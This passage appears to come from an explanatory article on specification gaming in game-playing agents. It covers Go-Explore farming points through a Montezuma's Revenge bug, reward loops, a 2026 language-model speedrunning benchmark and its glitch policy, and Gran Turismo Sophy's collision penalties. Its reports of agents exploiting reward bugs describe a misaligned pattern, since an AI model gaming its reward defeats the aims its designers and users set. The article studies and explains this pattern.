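Giving an agent unlimited freedom causes other problems. About 30% of Titan's alarms were false, so a person still has to check its reports. An agent may also find one rewarding bug and stop looking for others. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the Go-Explore agent could use a bug in Montezuma's Revenge to stay in the treasure room and collect points forever instead of moving on to the next level. RELINE's reward could lead to similar behavior, because the formula doesn't stop a kart from earning the bonus repeatedly around the same slow spot. Titan's record of what it has already tried should make such loops less likely.

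Researchers usually fix the bug and start again, though this takes patience. After Karl Sims repaired the faults in his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. William Punch used an evolutionary search to help physicists look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, but they ended the collaboration after the search violated another physical law.

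### Speedrunning

For a speedrunner, the value of a short cut through a wall depends on the category of the run.

Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, in *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, test whether language models can finish games quickly. Their benchmark appeared in 2026, when the strongest models could already complete many games, so completion alone no longer separated them. It covers ten titles:

- commercial games: Super Mario Bros., Super Mario Land, Mario Kart 64, Pokémon Blue/Red, Civilization and Wolfenstein 3D
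- free games: SuperTux, Tuxemon, TuxCart and the maze puzzle Astray

The paper's own list has Super Mario World in place of Super Mario Land, but the reported results are for Super Mario Land.

The models play in three settings. In the online setting, a model looks at the screen and chooses the next few button presses while the game runs. In the two offline settings, it never sees the screen. It writes out the button presses for a whole run, learns whether the run reached the goal and on which frame, and then revises the button presses, usually over 200 turns. In one offline setting the model starts from a finished run that the researchers supply, called a seed, and in the other it has to find a working run from scratch.

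In the online setting, three models reached the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue:

| Player | Frames | Approximate time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

Even the fastest model took four times as long as the human record, partly because it blacked out twice. In the offline setting, another model's biggest improvement to that run was avoiding the second blackout.

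The offline results in SuperTux show how much a starting point can hold an agent back. All the models given a seed started from the same run of 9,498 frames, and the best of them cut it to 8,412. Eight of the eleven models also found runs from scratch, which took between 1,844 and 2,405 frames. Even the slowest of these was more than three times as fast as the best run from the seed. Fujinuma and colleagues suggest that a model with a seed improves the details of the run but keeps its slow route. This is much like the local optimum in Road Runner.

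An agent has little to gain when its starting run is already good. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-sol a tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. from 2003, lasting 18,834 frames. After 200 turns, the model had saved three frames, or a twentieth of a second. This did not set a record, because the 2003 run was no longer the best of its kind. Combining two other near-optimal runs saved 26 frames over the faster one.

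Fujinuma and colleagues don't report whether any of the models used glitches. They mention that human runners have glitchless categories, and they give a newly discovered glitch in a 40-year-old game as an example of the sort of discovery they want to measure. Their benchmark counts only frames, and they describe no rule for or against glitches. In Pokémon, the slow times make it unlikely that any model skipped a large part of the route. The offline settings are a better place to look for glitches, because the game responds identically every time and a model can repeat a trick that must be timed to the exact frame.

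The human record in the Pokémon table comes from a run in the category "Any% glitchless". If a future model beats it using a glitch, such as walking through a wall, the two times will not be comparable. The benchmark could avoid this by naming a category for each game. Since an offline run is a list of button presses, the researchers could also publish it and let experienced speedrunners identify its techniques.

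Banning all glitches would remove much of what the benchmark is meant to test, because tidying up a known route takes less imagination than finding a new way through the game. But a model may have read about a famous game's glitches during training. Fujinuma and colleagues compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar but much less popular game. The best improvement on the seed was 24.4% in Pokémon and 5.9% in Tuxemon, and four of the eleven models never reached the first gym in Tuxemon. They infer that the models had learned about Pokémon from their training text, although Tuxemon may also be harder to speed up. A new glitch in an obscure game would therefore be better evidence of discovery than a well-known one in Super Mario Bros.

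### Racing against other people

A speedrunner who passes through a wall doesn't hinder anyone, but a racing driver may gain time by pushing another car off the road. In Gran Turismo, a realistic PlayStation racing game, an agent rewarded only for its progress would have an incentive to do this and to cut corners.

*Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony agent that beat a team of four top human players in October 2021 after losing to them in July. The researchers rewarded progress along the track and overtaking. To discourage short cuts and collisions, they subtracted points for leaving the track, touching walls and hitting other cars. The penalty for leaving the track grew with the car's speed, because a fast short cut gains more. Some collisions, such as running into a car from behind, carried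 an extra penalty.

Setting these penalties is difficult because the rules of sportsmanship are partly unwritten, and two cars can touch without either driver doing anything wrong. Suppose overtaking is worth 10 points and one attempt in five ends in contact, even with careful driving. With a penalty of 40 points for any contact, an attempt is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 points on average. With a penalty of 60, it is worth −2, so the agent does better by staying behind. Human opponents could then take advantage of its caution by driving close to it. With a penalty of only 5 points, the agent would have little reason to take care.

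A general ban on unexpected play would be a mistake here too. Discoveries such as an unusual line through a corner, or braking later than any human driver dares, make an agent worth racing against and learning from. Ramming the car in front may gain just as much time, but it spoils the race for the other drivers.
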